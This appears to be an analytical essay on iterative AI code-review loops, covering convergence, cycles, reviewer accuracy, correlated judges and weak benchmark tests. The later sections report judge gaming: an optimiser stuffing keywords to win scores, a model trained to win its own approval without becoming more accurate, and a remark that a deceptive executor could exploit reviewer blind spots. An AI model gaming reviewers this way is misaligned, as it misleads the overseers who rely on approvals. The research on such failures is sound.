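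In a review loop, the code takes the place of $x$ and the critique takes the place of the gradient. The critique is noisy because the reviewer can be wrong. The size of the edit is the step size, and approval is the test for having reached a minimum.

Some researchers have taken this comparison literally in systems that improve prompts. A model explains how an output should change and how the prompt should change to produce that output, advice the researchers call a "textual gradient". The model then rewrites the prompt. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by supplying wrong answers to the training questions, which should have made the prompts worse if the advice worked like a gradient. But with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, the resulting prompts did not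 do significantly worse than prompts developed with the right answers.

Melcer and colleagues think the process mostly taught general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely taught lessons from individual questions. The experiment could reliably detect only large effects. A wrong critique probably does more harm to code, because code has to produce particular outputs. Melcer and colleagues also note that nobody has defined the step size in these systems.

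### What would make a loop settle

For gradient descent, one guarantee applies if the loss can't fall below some minimum and its gradient never changes faster than a fixed rate $M$. Then

$$L(x_{t+1}) \le L(x_t) - \alpha\left(1-\frac{\alpha M}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(x_t)\|^2$$

so any step size below $2/M$ lowers the loss at every step until the ground is nearly flat. For $x^2$, $M$ is 2, which is why $x$ stopped getting closer to zero at $\alpha = 1$. The flat place may be a shallow dip and not the lowest point.

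Programs have no slope, but a simpler version of the argument works for them. Suppose we count a program's defects in a fixed way, and every round that changes the code lowers the count by at least one. A program with ten defects can then change at most ten times. It also can't return to an earlier version, because every earlier version has more defects. The loop must therefore settle, though possibly with defects left.

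Some proofs assume this kind of progress. The convergence theorem in *The 4/δ Bound* (2025), a paper since withdrawn, assumes that the program has a fixed chance of passing each stage and that a verified program never becomes unverified.

Review loops rarely have a fixed count of defects. The closest substitute is the reviewer's list of findings, and the reviewer may apply different standards each time. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports nine rounds of checking the instructions for a multi-agent system, which produced 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 findings. The number fell unevenly because early fixes exposed inconsistencies that other faults had hidden, and because the audit became able to find new kinds of defect. The most consequential finding in practice was the only one from round eight, in which one component sent a value as `priority_score`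 and the next expected `fix_priority`. A team that stopped after round six, which also produced only one finding, would have missed it.

The reviewer may also look beyond the change it is supposed to review. InfoQ describes a reviewer on the Claude Code project that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. In a large, old codebase, such a reviewer might never run out of findings.

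*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes one way to keep the list of review comments fixed. Its agents write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. After an automated reviewer comments on a proposed change, a repair agent works through the comments until none remain or it has made five passes. The revised version doesn't get a fresh review, because this "would risk an unending review loop". The list can therefore only get shorter, but the reviewer won't catch any faults the repairs introduce. Lean can still reject a broken proof, whereas a loop without an outside check would have nothing to catch a bad repair.

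If the target changes partway through, a loop can lose its progress. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the share of valid outputs rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds of repair. The experimenters then introduced a mismatch into the prompt, and by round six the share had fallen to 12%. Fresh attempts on the same budget showed no comparable decline.

A test suite does provide a fixed measure, the number of failing tests. If the system keeps an edit only when it reduces that number, the loop can't return to an earlier version of the code. But the code it settles on may still be wrong in ways those tests don't check, and the hotel's function passed its one test from the start.

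The other standard guarantee concerns distances. Let $T(C)$ be the code that one round produces from code $C$, and let $d$ measure how different two programs are, for example by the number of lines that differ. If there is a number $q$ below 1 for which

$$d(T(C), T(C')) \le q\,d(C, C')$$

holds for every pair of programs, then each round brings any two programs closer together. By a result called Banach's fixed-point theorem, every starting program then ends up as the same final program. With $q = 0.5$, two versions that differ in ten lines would differ in at most five after one round, two after the next, then one, then none.

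A good review loop shouldn't meet this condition. Two correct programs can do the same job in different ways, and the loop should leave both unchanged, so the distance between them stays the same.

### Fixed points and cycles

If the executor sees only the current code and always gives the same output for the same input, a loop whose programs stay below a given length must eventually return to an earlier version, because there are only finitely many such programs. From then on, it repeats the same sequence. A version that a round returns unchanged is called a fixed point, while several versions that repeat in order form a cycle. Oscillation is a looser term for going back and forth between similar versions, whether or not any of them recurs exactly.

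The loop could easily cycle on the hotel's function. Suppose the executor has fixed the nested ranges, and the task still says only to merge ranges that overlap. The reviewer notices that closures on 1–5 March and 6–8 March leave the hotel shut for eight consecutive days, and recommends merging them. The executor changes the condition so that a range also merges with the previous one if it starts the day after that one ends. In the next round, the reviewer compares the code with the task and objects that it merges ranges that don't overlap. The executor removes the change, and the code is the same as it was two rounds earlier.

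Both complaints are reasonable, and the executor did what each one asked. More rounds won't help, because the task doesn't specify which behaviour the hotel wants. An executor that could also see the first complaint might notice the contradiction and ask about it, but one that sees only the latest critique has no reason to ask.

Some loops that rewrite text settle, and others don't. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that a model asked repeatedly to improve the abstract of a research paper stopped changing it after an average of 2.6 rounds, with temperature, the setting for randomness, at zero. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text 15 times in a row, and each version tended to resemble the one from two steps before. The instruction may matter as much as the model, because a sentence can always be paraphrased again,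 while an abstract can reach a point where the model finds nothing left to improve. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that some prompts made a loop settle and others made it wander, though none produced a cycle.

The same difference appears with code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files for readability in five successive rounds, at temperature 0 and with no memory of earlier rounds. The share of lines left unchanged rose from 45% in the first round to 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% in the next four. But when the prompt emphasised variable and function names, renaming still affected about a fifth of the lines in the later rounds, and some names changed back and forth. Several names may be equally good, and the prompt didn't specify when to stop choosing between them.

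Peitek and colleagues also ran the existing tests for 154 of the files. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point with each round, usually because a rewrite mishandled an unusual case such as empty input, so the code became slightly less correct as it settled. The average file also grew from 58 lines of code to 73. The experiment had no reviewer, and the model's task was to make the code readable, so the results don't show how quickly a loop settles when it is fixing bugs.

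The experiment gives a rough test of whether each round brings programs closer together. Peitek and colleagues made two altered copies of every file, one without comments and one with meaningless names and comments, and put all three versions through the same rounds. On their similarity score, the copy without comments fell from 0.98 to about 0.87 relative to the original, while the copy with meaningless names and comments rose from 0.85 to about 0.87. They interpret this as convergence on a common form, but the scores only show that both copies ended up about equally far from the original, and the copy without comments had started much closer. The score is also an imperfect measure of distance because it leaves out inserted and deleted lines.

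A loop can also keep returning to earlier versions of a program when there is nothing to fix. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked models to modify a small program 300 times in a row. The programs controlled an agent moving around a grid, and any valid program was acceptable. In the main experiment, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 71% of the runs produced fewer than 100 different programs. Random changes to the same starting programs produced about 270. Some runs spent most of their 300 steps alternating between two versions.

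The models varied widely in how often they repeated programs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on could complete a run without producing the same program twice. The set-up favoured no program over another, so the recurring programs must reflect the models' own tendencies. Those tendencies could also be part of the reason when a coding loop settles.

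### Fixing bugs that aren't there

The most direct evidence on whether bug-fixing loops settle comes from *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, September 2026). The study used 20 competitive-programming problems, each with 40 C++ solutions submitted by people, some correct and some not. The programs were short, with a median of about 40 lines. In each round, a model looked for bugs and fixed any it found, and the result went into the next round.

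The prompt stated that the program might or might not contain bugs, but did not include the problem the program was meant to solve, any test results, or any record of earlier rounds. Hidden tests, 23 per problem on average, determined whether each version was correct.

The experiment tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B. In one condition, the model rewrote the whole file with corrections. In the other, it named the single most important bug and replaced one block of code, or reported that there were no bugs. At temperature 0, a run ended as soon as a version of the file repeated. At temperature 0.7, where outputs vary, runs could last for 100 rounds.

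The table shows the repair and damage rates per round, as percentages. A run that started with correct code could break it and later repair it, so every condition has both rates.

| Model and type of edit | Temperature | Repair, correct start | Damage, correct start | Repair, incorrect start | Damage, incorrect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single block | 0 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 2.3 | 26.1 |
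| Gemini, whole file | 0 | 4.0 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen, single block | 0 | 4.1 | 42.4 | 0.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen, whole file | 0 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini, single block | 0.7 | 2.0 | 21.6 | 0.7 | 18.7 |
| Gemini, whole file | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, single block | 0.7 | 0.5 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| Qwen, whole file | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons. Among runs that started with correct code, the worst case was Qwen with single-block edits at temperature 0, which broke 42.4% of correct programs per round and repaired 4.1% of wrong ones. If those rates held, about 9% of the programs would be correct in the long run.

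The exception was Gemini, which repaired 10.1% and broke 7.3% when it rewrote whole files that started out wrong. The correct programs in those runs were ones Gemini had just repaired, and it broke them less than half as often as it broke correct programs written by people. This fits a suggestion by Wang-Lin and colleagues that a model can often write a program correctly in only one way and labels other correct versions as buggy. When it can rewrite the whole file, it switches to its own version, but when it can change only one block, it has to work with a design it doesn't identify as correct.

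Single-block edits are also a disadvantage when a fix needs changes in two places, because the first edit leaves the program broken unless the next round makes the second. With no memory of the first edit, the model may undo it instead.

The rates for whole-file edits at temperature 0.7 may be much lower because the longer runs probably include many rounds after the code had mostly settled, when there was little left to repair or break. The lower rates don't necessarily mean that randomness made the models less likely to break working code.

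At temperature 0, single-block edits also led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits, and runs took more rounds to reach a cycle or a fixed point. In one two-round cycle, Gemini was editing a program that measured the length of part of an email address. It changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Both edits contradicted its explanations. The first explanation was that the length should be `l - k + 1`, which was already in the code, but Gemini then removed the `+ 1`. The second was that `l - k + 1` was wrong, but Gemini then restored it.

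Some cycles contained both correct and incorrect programs. When a cycle has one of each, the code alternates between correct and incorrect each round, so a cap of four rounds and a cap of five would give opposite results.

Some runs reached a fixed point because the model reported no bugs. Others stopped changing because the model described a bug but replaced the code with an identical copy, or tried to replace a passage that wasn't in the file. Some runs broke down when the model repeated the same comment over and over.

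Wang-Lin and colleagues then looked inside Qwen for the source of these false alarms. They asked it whether various programs contained a bug and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads. They then subtracted the average activations for programs it confidently called bug-free from the average for those it confidently called buggy. The resulting direction separated the two groups almost perfectly in some of the later layers. It didn't simply encode the answer "yes", since it was no more similar to the model's internal signal for "yes" than a random direction was, and adding it to the activations also changed how many issues the model counted in a separate task.

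Subtracting this "buggy code" direction while the loop ran stopped all edits, so every correct program stayed correct and none of the wrong ones got fixed. Adding it produced slightly more rounds of editing, but runs then often ended because the model tried to replace code that didn't exist. Strongly adding the direction made the model write that a program printing "Hello, World!" was correct and also contained a bug. Strongly subtracting it made the model accept "Hello, Word!" as correct. The direction therefore seems to represent the model's belief that there is a bug, whether or not one exists. Turning it down reduces false alarms but increases missed bugs, and doesn't make the model better at telling good code from bad.

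These results come from two small models and single-file programs. The most important limitation is that the models weren't given the problem statement, and without it a model often can't infer what a program is supposed to output. A model given the task, a test result or a record of its last edit would probably do better, and most real loops provide at least one of these. The study is best read as a measure of how a loop performs when it relies almost entirely on the model's own judgement of whether the code looks wrong.

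### Reviewers who disagree about the fix

A loop with a clear task can also fail to settle. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes one run of the company's own test. Contrast sells software security products, so it has an interest in showing how AI review can fail, but its account is detailed enough to follow.

The task was to make changing an email address safer by requiring users to enter their password and then confirm the change with a token sent to their old address. The executor built this correctly but left in place an older route for updating user records, which still accepted a new email address without either check. The security reviewer spotted the bypass in the first round.

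The executor responded by changing the code to reject any update that contained an email address. This broke other parts of the application, which routinely sent back the whole user record, including the email. The executor repaired those parts in the next round, and four reviewers then reported the bypass again. A third round didn't fix it either, and the loop stopped because it had used up its budget. After about half an hour, there were 37 findings, seven of which should have blocked the change, compared with one blocking finding in the first round.

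Contrast Security blames the wording of the reviews. All the reviewers agreed that the bypass was real, but one recommended that the old route should "reject" the email address, another "strip" it, and a third "ignore" it. The executor received these recommendations as a list, with nothing to show that they were alternatives.

This can't be the whole explanation, because stripping the address and ignoring it have almost the same effect, and either would have closed the bypass without breaking the rest of the application. Only rejecting the address, which the executor tried first, caused trouble. The sequence looks more like the hotel's cycle, in which fixing one complaint brings back another. The executor needed to satisfy two requirements at once, but in each round it dealt with the one the reviewers had just raised. Contrast makes the related point that the fix required two functions to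 behave consistently, while the executor revised one file at a time.

The rise in findings also overstates how much worse the code became, since several reviewers reported the same flaw. Contrast chose this run because it failed, and most of the runs in its wider set of tests settled without trouble.

The case does show a difference between critiques and gradients. Averaging the gradients from thousands of training examples still gives a sensible direction to move in, but an executor can't average "reject" and "strip". Someone has to choose one, and a loop that only collects comments from several reviewers has nobody to do that.

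### Step size, noise and overshoot

In gradient descent, the usual way to reduce overshoot is to take smaller steps. The equivalent for a coding loop would be to make small edits, and some evidence supports this. Imbue (2026), a company that builds AI coding tools, looked at 15 tasks that its agent had already solved. A reviewer found issues in eight, and in one of those the agent went beyond the reviewer's comment and broke the code. Imbue calls this overreach and says it is common among the failures it has seen. It also reports that long, detailed review comments encouraged overreach more than short summaries did. The harmful reviews in the study by Xiang and colleagues, which often replaced a working design, fit the same pattern.

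But in the experiment by Wang-Lin and colleagues, the smaller edits did much more damage. A smaller step is safer in gradient descent because it has a smaller effect, but just removing `+ 1` can make a correct program fail every test. It therefore makes more sense to limit an edit to the problem the reviewer raised and let the executor change as many lines as that problem requires.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about noise. Large networks train on random samples of their data, so every step points slightly the wrong way, but the errors average out over many steps, especially if the steps get smaller. A loop can also recover from some bad critiques if an outside check exposes them. In *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), agents write code that designs mechanical structures. In one case the reviewer's correction introduced a new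 error instead of fixing the old one. Running the program exposed the failure, which went back into the loop, and the agents eventually produced a working version.

Consistent errors don't average out. If every gradient in the $x^2$ example contains the same error $b$, each step becomes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha(2x_t + b)$$

and $x$ settles at $-b/2$ instead of zero, just as quickly and smoothly as before. A reviewer's blind spot has a similar effect on code.

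Overshoot and oscillation are easier to measure when each output is a single answer. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) borrows from control theory, the study of systems such as thermostats that correct themselves using feedback. Its system gives each answer an error score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, based on whether five independent answers agree, the model's stated confidence, and whether each reasoning step follows from the one before. If the score is above 0.7, the model redoes its work from the faulty step onward. For lower scores that still suggest an error, the model makes only small edits, so the system has something like an adjustable step size.

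In their terms, a run has converged if the score changes by less than 0.05 in the last round. It has overshot if a revision raises the score by more than 0.1, and it oscillates if an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier but not the one in between. They tested several methods with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning problems, none of which involved writing code. CyberCorrect could revise each answer up to three times. All figures are percentages:

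| Method | Final accuracy | Converged | Overshot | Oscillated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reconsider | 61.2 | 48.3 | 22.7 | 14.5 |
| Self-Refine | 70.3 | 62.1 | 18.3 | 11.2 |
| Reflexion | 71.9 | 65.7 | 16.1 | 9.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification, which checks an answer through smaller questions | 73.6 | 71.4 | 13.9 | 8.4 |
| CyberCorrect | 79.8 | 81.2 | 8.2 | 3.6 |

The methods that settled more often were also more accurate, and a vague request to reconsider did worst on every measure. When Wu and colleagues removed CyberCorrect's rule for restoring the previous answer after an overshoot, the overshoot rate rose from 8.2% to 15.6% and accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

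Part of the improvement in overshoot may come from how Wu and colleagues measure it, because they use the same score to trigger the rule and to decide whether a revision counts as an overshoot. With at most three revisions, the oscillation rate also can't distinguish a lasting cycle from a single change that the model then reversed. The convergence rate doesn't depend on the reference answer, so a run that keeps returning the same wrong answer with the same score counts as converged.

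## What a reviewer's approval says about correctness

A loop can settle and end in approval with the wrong code, so a developer needs to know how much confidence an approval deserves. Take a batch of programs that a reviewer sees for the first time. As before, let $p$ be the share that are correct, $r$ the reviewer's recall and $f$ its false-rejection rate. The formula for resampling until approval also gives the chance that any program the reviewer approves is correct. It is easier to work with as odds, meaning the number of correct programs for every wrong one:

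$$\text{odds after approval} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-f}{1-r}$$

With $r=0.8$ and $f=0.1$, an approval multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 4.5. On an easy task where 90% of programs are correct before review, 98% of the approved ones are correct. The figure falls to 82% if half are correct before review, and to 53% on a hard task where only 20% are.

As in the calculation for the whole loop, recall usually matters much more than false rejections. A reviewer that rejects half of all correct programs wastes a lot of work, but if it catches 95% of the wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds of correctness by 10.

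On short programs with planted bugs, an approval can be very strong evidence that the code is correct. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave a verdict with an explanation and a fix. They approved 0.8% of the buggy programs and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. At those rates, if 90% of programs were correct, about one approval in a thousand would be wrong.

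Approval was much weaker evidence of correctness in an experiment where the wrong programs came from a model's own attempts at the task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B attempt 120 LiveCodeBench problems and showed the results to three reviewer models that couldn't run the code. They approved 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong programs. The reviewers were small, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, so the source of the bugs may explain only part of the difference.

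### One executor and three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested the effect of changing only the reviewer. The September experiment used 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. The executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered each problem once and got 52 right. Each reviewer judged the same 100 answers without seeing the answer key. If it rejected an answer, the executor received the critique and revised once, and no reviewer checked the revision.

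One of the three reviewers was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself. Another was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from a different family. The weakest was Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

| Result | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers, out of 100 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Wrong first answers rejected (recall) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) | 2 of 48 (4%) |
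| Correct first answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 0 of 52 |
| After rejection, wrong → correct | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| After rejection, wrong → a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| After rejection, wrong → unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| After rejection, correct → wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| After rejection, correct → unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Approved first answers that were correct | 34 of 41 (83%) | 51 of 72 (71%) | 52 of 98 (53%) |

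Tanveer doesn't report the last row, but it follows from the counts above it. Gemini's approval of its own answers seems to have been the most reliable sign of correctness, because it approved only seven wrong ones. But gpt-oss-20b produced a larger gain, 12 points compared with Gemini's 6.

This is possible because an approval leaves the answer as it is. Accuracy can rise only when rejected answers are repaired, and gpt-oss-20b did better on these. Its 28 rejections led to 12 repairs and broke no correct answers, while Gemini's 59 led to 9 repairs and broke 3. Gemini's reviews would have broken more if the executor hadn't ignored most of the mistaken critiques. After self-review, 59 of the 100 final answers had been rejected and never reviewed again, and only 24 of those 59 were correct.

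Which reviewer is more useful therefore depends on what happens to rejected work. If a person handles every rejected answer, the approved answers that remain are 34 right and 7 wrong with self-review, and 51 right and 21 wrong with gpt-oss-20b. Self-review lets fewer errors through but leaves the person many more answers to handle.

Gemini rejected some answers on invented grounds. In one case, it rejected the correct answer, 17, citing a theorem about circles through nine points of a triangle, and the executor changed the answer to 7. Llama often just restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct, so its approval raised the chance of a right answer only from 52% to 53%.

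The figures for gpt-oss-20b are uncertain because 16 of its reviews hit the provider's usage limit, and Tanveer counted these unreadable reviews as approvals. If all 16 were of wrong answers, 51 of its 56 real approvals (91%) were of correct answers. If all 16 were of correct answers, only 35 (63%) were. So self-review's approvals may not have been more reliable than gpt-oss-20b's. The difference in final accuracy between these two reviewers could also be due to chance, though gpt-oss-20b's gain over no review is too large to be explained that way.

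The tasks were math problems, not code, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution to save space. A code reviewer that could read the whole change and run it might have quite different rates.

### A second approval

If one approval isn't enough, a team can ask for another. As Han showed, the second adds less if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If each approves a share $a$ of wrong programs and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$, both approve

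$$a^2 + \rho\,a(1-a)$$

With $a=0.2$ and $\rho=0.39$, both reviewers approve 10% of wrong programs, compared with 4% if they were independent. The second reviewer approves about half of the wrong programs that the first one approved, instead of a fifth.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

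$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like these can't raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

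People often disagree about these questions too, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review.

In Zhou's experiment, all three reviewers approved 16.4% of the wrong programs, about 2.4 times as many as they would have if they had erred independently. Part of the overlap could arise because two of the three were Qwen models, and part because some bugs are harder for any reviewer to see. The cause makes little difference to a team counting approvals, since the reviewers miss the same bugs either way.

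*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Strong models make fewer mistakes, but adding a second one as a reviewer may help less than its accuracy suggests.

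This limits what a reviewer from another family can add. Lu and colleagues found that such reviewers helped more than self-review, but in Kohli's panel the average correlation was only slightly lower between families (0.39) than within them (about 0.44). Each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies.

Reviewing systems that differ in more than the model may do better. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones each system caught. For two of the best systems, the correlation between the errors they caught was 0.27 overall and only 0.04 for errors in citations and numbers. The two were designed separately, which fits Han's advice to vary the kind of check.

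Another problem is self-preference, which *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. If self-preference raised a reviewer's approval rate from 90% to 95% for its own correct programs and from 20% to 40% for its own wrong ones, its approval would multiply the odds that a program is correct by 2.4 instead of 4.5.

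Models don't always favour their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found biases from −38% to +90% on one dataset. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini rejected a third of its own correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, and more so when the same company had made both. They attribute this to shared errors. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks the wrong answer as right, so what looks like favouritism may be a failure to recognise the error.

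A judge can also have low measured bias and still be inaccurate. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) measures bias by comparing how many programs a judge calls correct with how many pass the tests. If five of ten programs are correct and a judge approves only the other five, it is wrong about all ten, but its bias is zero because the totals match.

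### Reviewers who read each other's reviews

Several of the systems described earlier let reviewers exchange comments until they agree, but a study of AI paper reviewers suggests caution about such agreement. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences, then compared the models' reviews with the human reviews on record. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as another human did, but the eight together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers and missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

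When the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Nine models also made the final decision to accept or reject each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read the AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews.

Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgment and improved the scores. The benchmark is human opinion, in the form of conference decisions that may be wrong, whereas whether code has a bug is usually a matter of fact. Code reviewers can also settle some disagreements by running the code. When they don't run it, a team would do better to collect the reviewers' verdicts before they see each other's.

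Agreement between reviewers isn't enough on its own to establish how accurate they are. In an example from *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers. Unless the reviewers make errors independently, their pattern of recommendations is equally consistent with experts accepting all 200 papers or none of them.

The overlap becomes useful once experts have checked the recommendations. Among the acceptable papers that the third reviewer passed over, the other two reviewers each found 30 that the other missed, and both found 6. If those two work independently, they both missed about $30\times30/6 = 150$ more, and the number is higher if they tend to overlook the same papers. A team could use the same calculation on confirmed bugs to estimate a rough minimum for how many its reviewers are missing.

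### Passing tests as a form of approval

A test suite also approves or rejects code, so it has a recall and a false-rejection rate like any other reviewer. Unlike other reviewers, it gives the same result every time, which makes its mistakes easier to study but doesn't make them less likely.

An extreme case comes from the programs and tests released with *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated that study and found that the tests for one set of problems were inside a function that was never called, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones.

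The replication used stronger tests, but these had gaps too. Of 424 programs that passed and were counted as correct, 79 were defective, though 29 of these failed only at extreme numerical values. For 135 of the 424 programs, at least one AI reviewer had rejected the code, and at least 77 of those programs were defective. A study that relied only on the tests would have recorded these as false rejections.

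Real projects' tests have similar gaps. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, took 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They then added tests to cover lines that the fix affected but no test ran. They also had a model write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

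In one task, Django had to send a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be a string. The original test tried only a string password, so twenty-five patches passed even though they didn't convert the password to a string and would fail with a numeric one.

This example also shows how hard it is to decide what a test should require. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, is a request to change how Django starts the other program, and it doesn't mention numerical passwords. A patch that doesn't handle them has a real bug, but it may still make the full change requested. If some of the new tests are too strict, fewer than 20% of the patches were wrong.

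Tests that are too strict cause the opposite error. The February audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covered 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each. They found serious faults in 59.4%, mostly in the tests:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix without that name fails.
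- In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description doesn't mention. In one case, the original change fixed three separate issues, and the description covers only one of them.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit left out the problems that o3 solved reliably, so the 16% is compatible with the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged as too strict.

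OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought were almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning on one task, the model named a parameter that was required by the tests but not by the description, along with the Django version that had introduced it. A pass on such a task is weak evidence that the model could write correct code for a problem it hadn't seen.

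OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass.

A benchmark can fail correct patches on some tasks and pass wrong ones on others, and the two errors partly cancel in the total score. They don't cancel in a loop, because a weak test ends the loop with a bug still in the code, and an overly strict test sends correct code back for revision.

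### Revising until the reviewer approves

An approval in a late round is usually weaker evidence of correctness than one in the first round. Suppose a loop works on 100 tasks. On 50 of them, each version the executor writes has an 80% chance of being correct, and on the other 50, no version is correct. The reviewer approves 90% of correct versions and 20% of wrong ones, and the loop stops at the first approval.

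| Round | Correct programs approved | Wrong programs approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 24% |

The reviewer is as accurate in the third round as in the first, but by then most of the tasks the executor can do have left the loop. Each new attempt at a task the executor can't do gives the reviewer another chance to approve incorrect code.

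The critiques can add to this effect because they show the executor which faults the reviewer notices. Revision then removes those faults and leaves the rest, as it did with the hotel's function. This can happen even if the executor doesn't intend to deceive anyone, though a model that did could exploit the same weaknesses.

Zhou studied selecting programs by reviewer approval, without revising them. For each of the 120 coding problems, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs and then, as the reviewer, chose the one it preferred. It approved about 88% of the chosen programs, but only 29% passed hidden tests, a gap of 59 percentage points. Programs taken at random passed almost as often (27%), but the gap between their approval and pass rates was only 20 points. When an 8-billion-parameter reviewer judged the same programs, the gap was still 38 points.

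Choosing from 16 finished programs isn't the same as revising one, but a loop that stops at the first approval also keeps whichever version the reviewer prefers. An automatic optimiser in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) did more than select outputs. It found that its judge gave weight to certain keywords, and rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with standard text full of them. The judge then gave higher scores, although the added text meant nothing.

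The effect is even stronger when a model is trained to win approval. Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to produce arithmetic answers that it would itself approve, in a format that suppressed most of its reasoning. The model approved 72% of its own answers before training and 94% after, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A panel of models from three families, whose approval had to be unanimous, accepted 55% of the wrong answers after the training, up from 44% before.

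A reviewer can wrongly approve only wrong answers, so the gap between approval and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason normally, about 84% of its answers were right before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points. The risk of wrong approval is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of the executor's ability, where a team probably relies on review the most.

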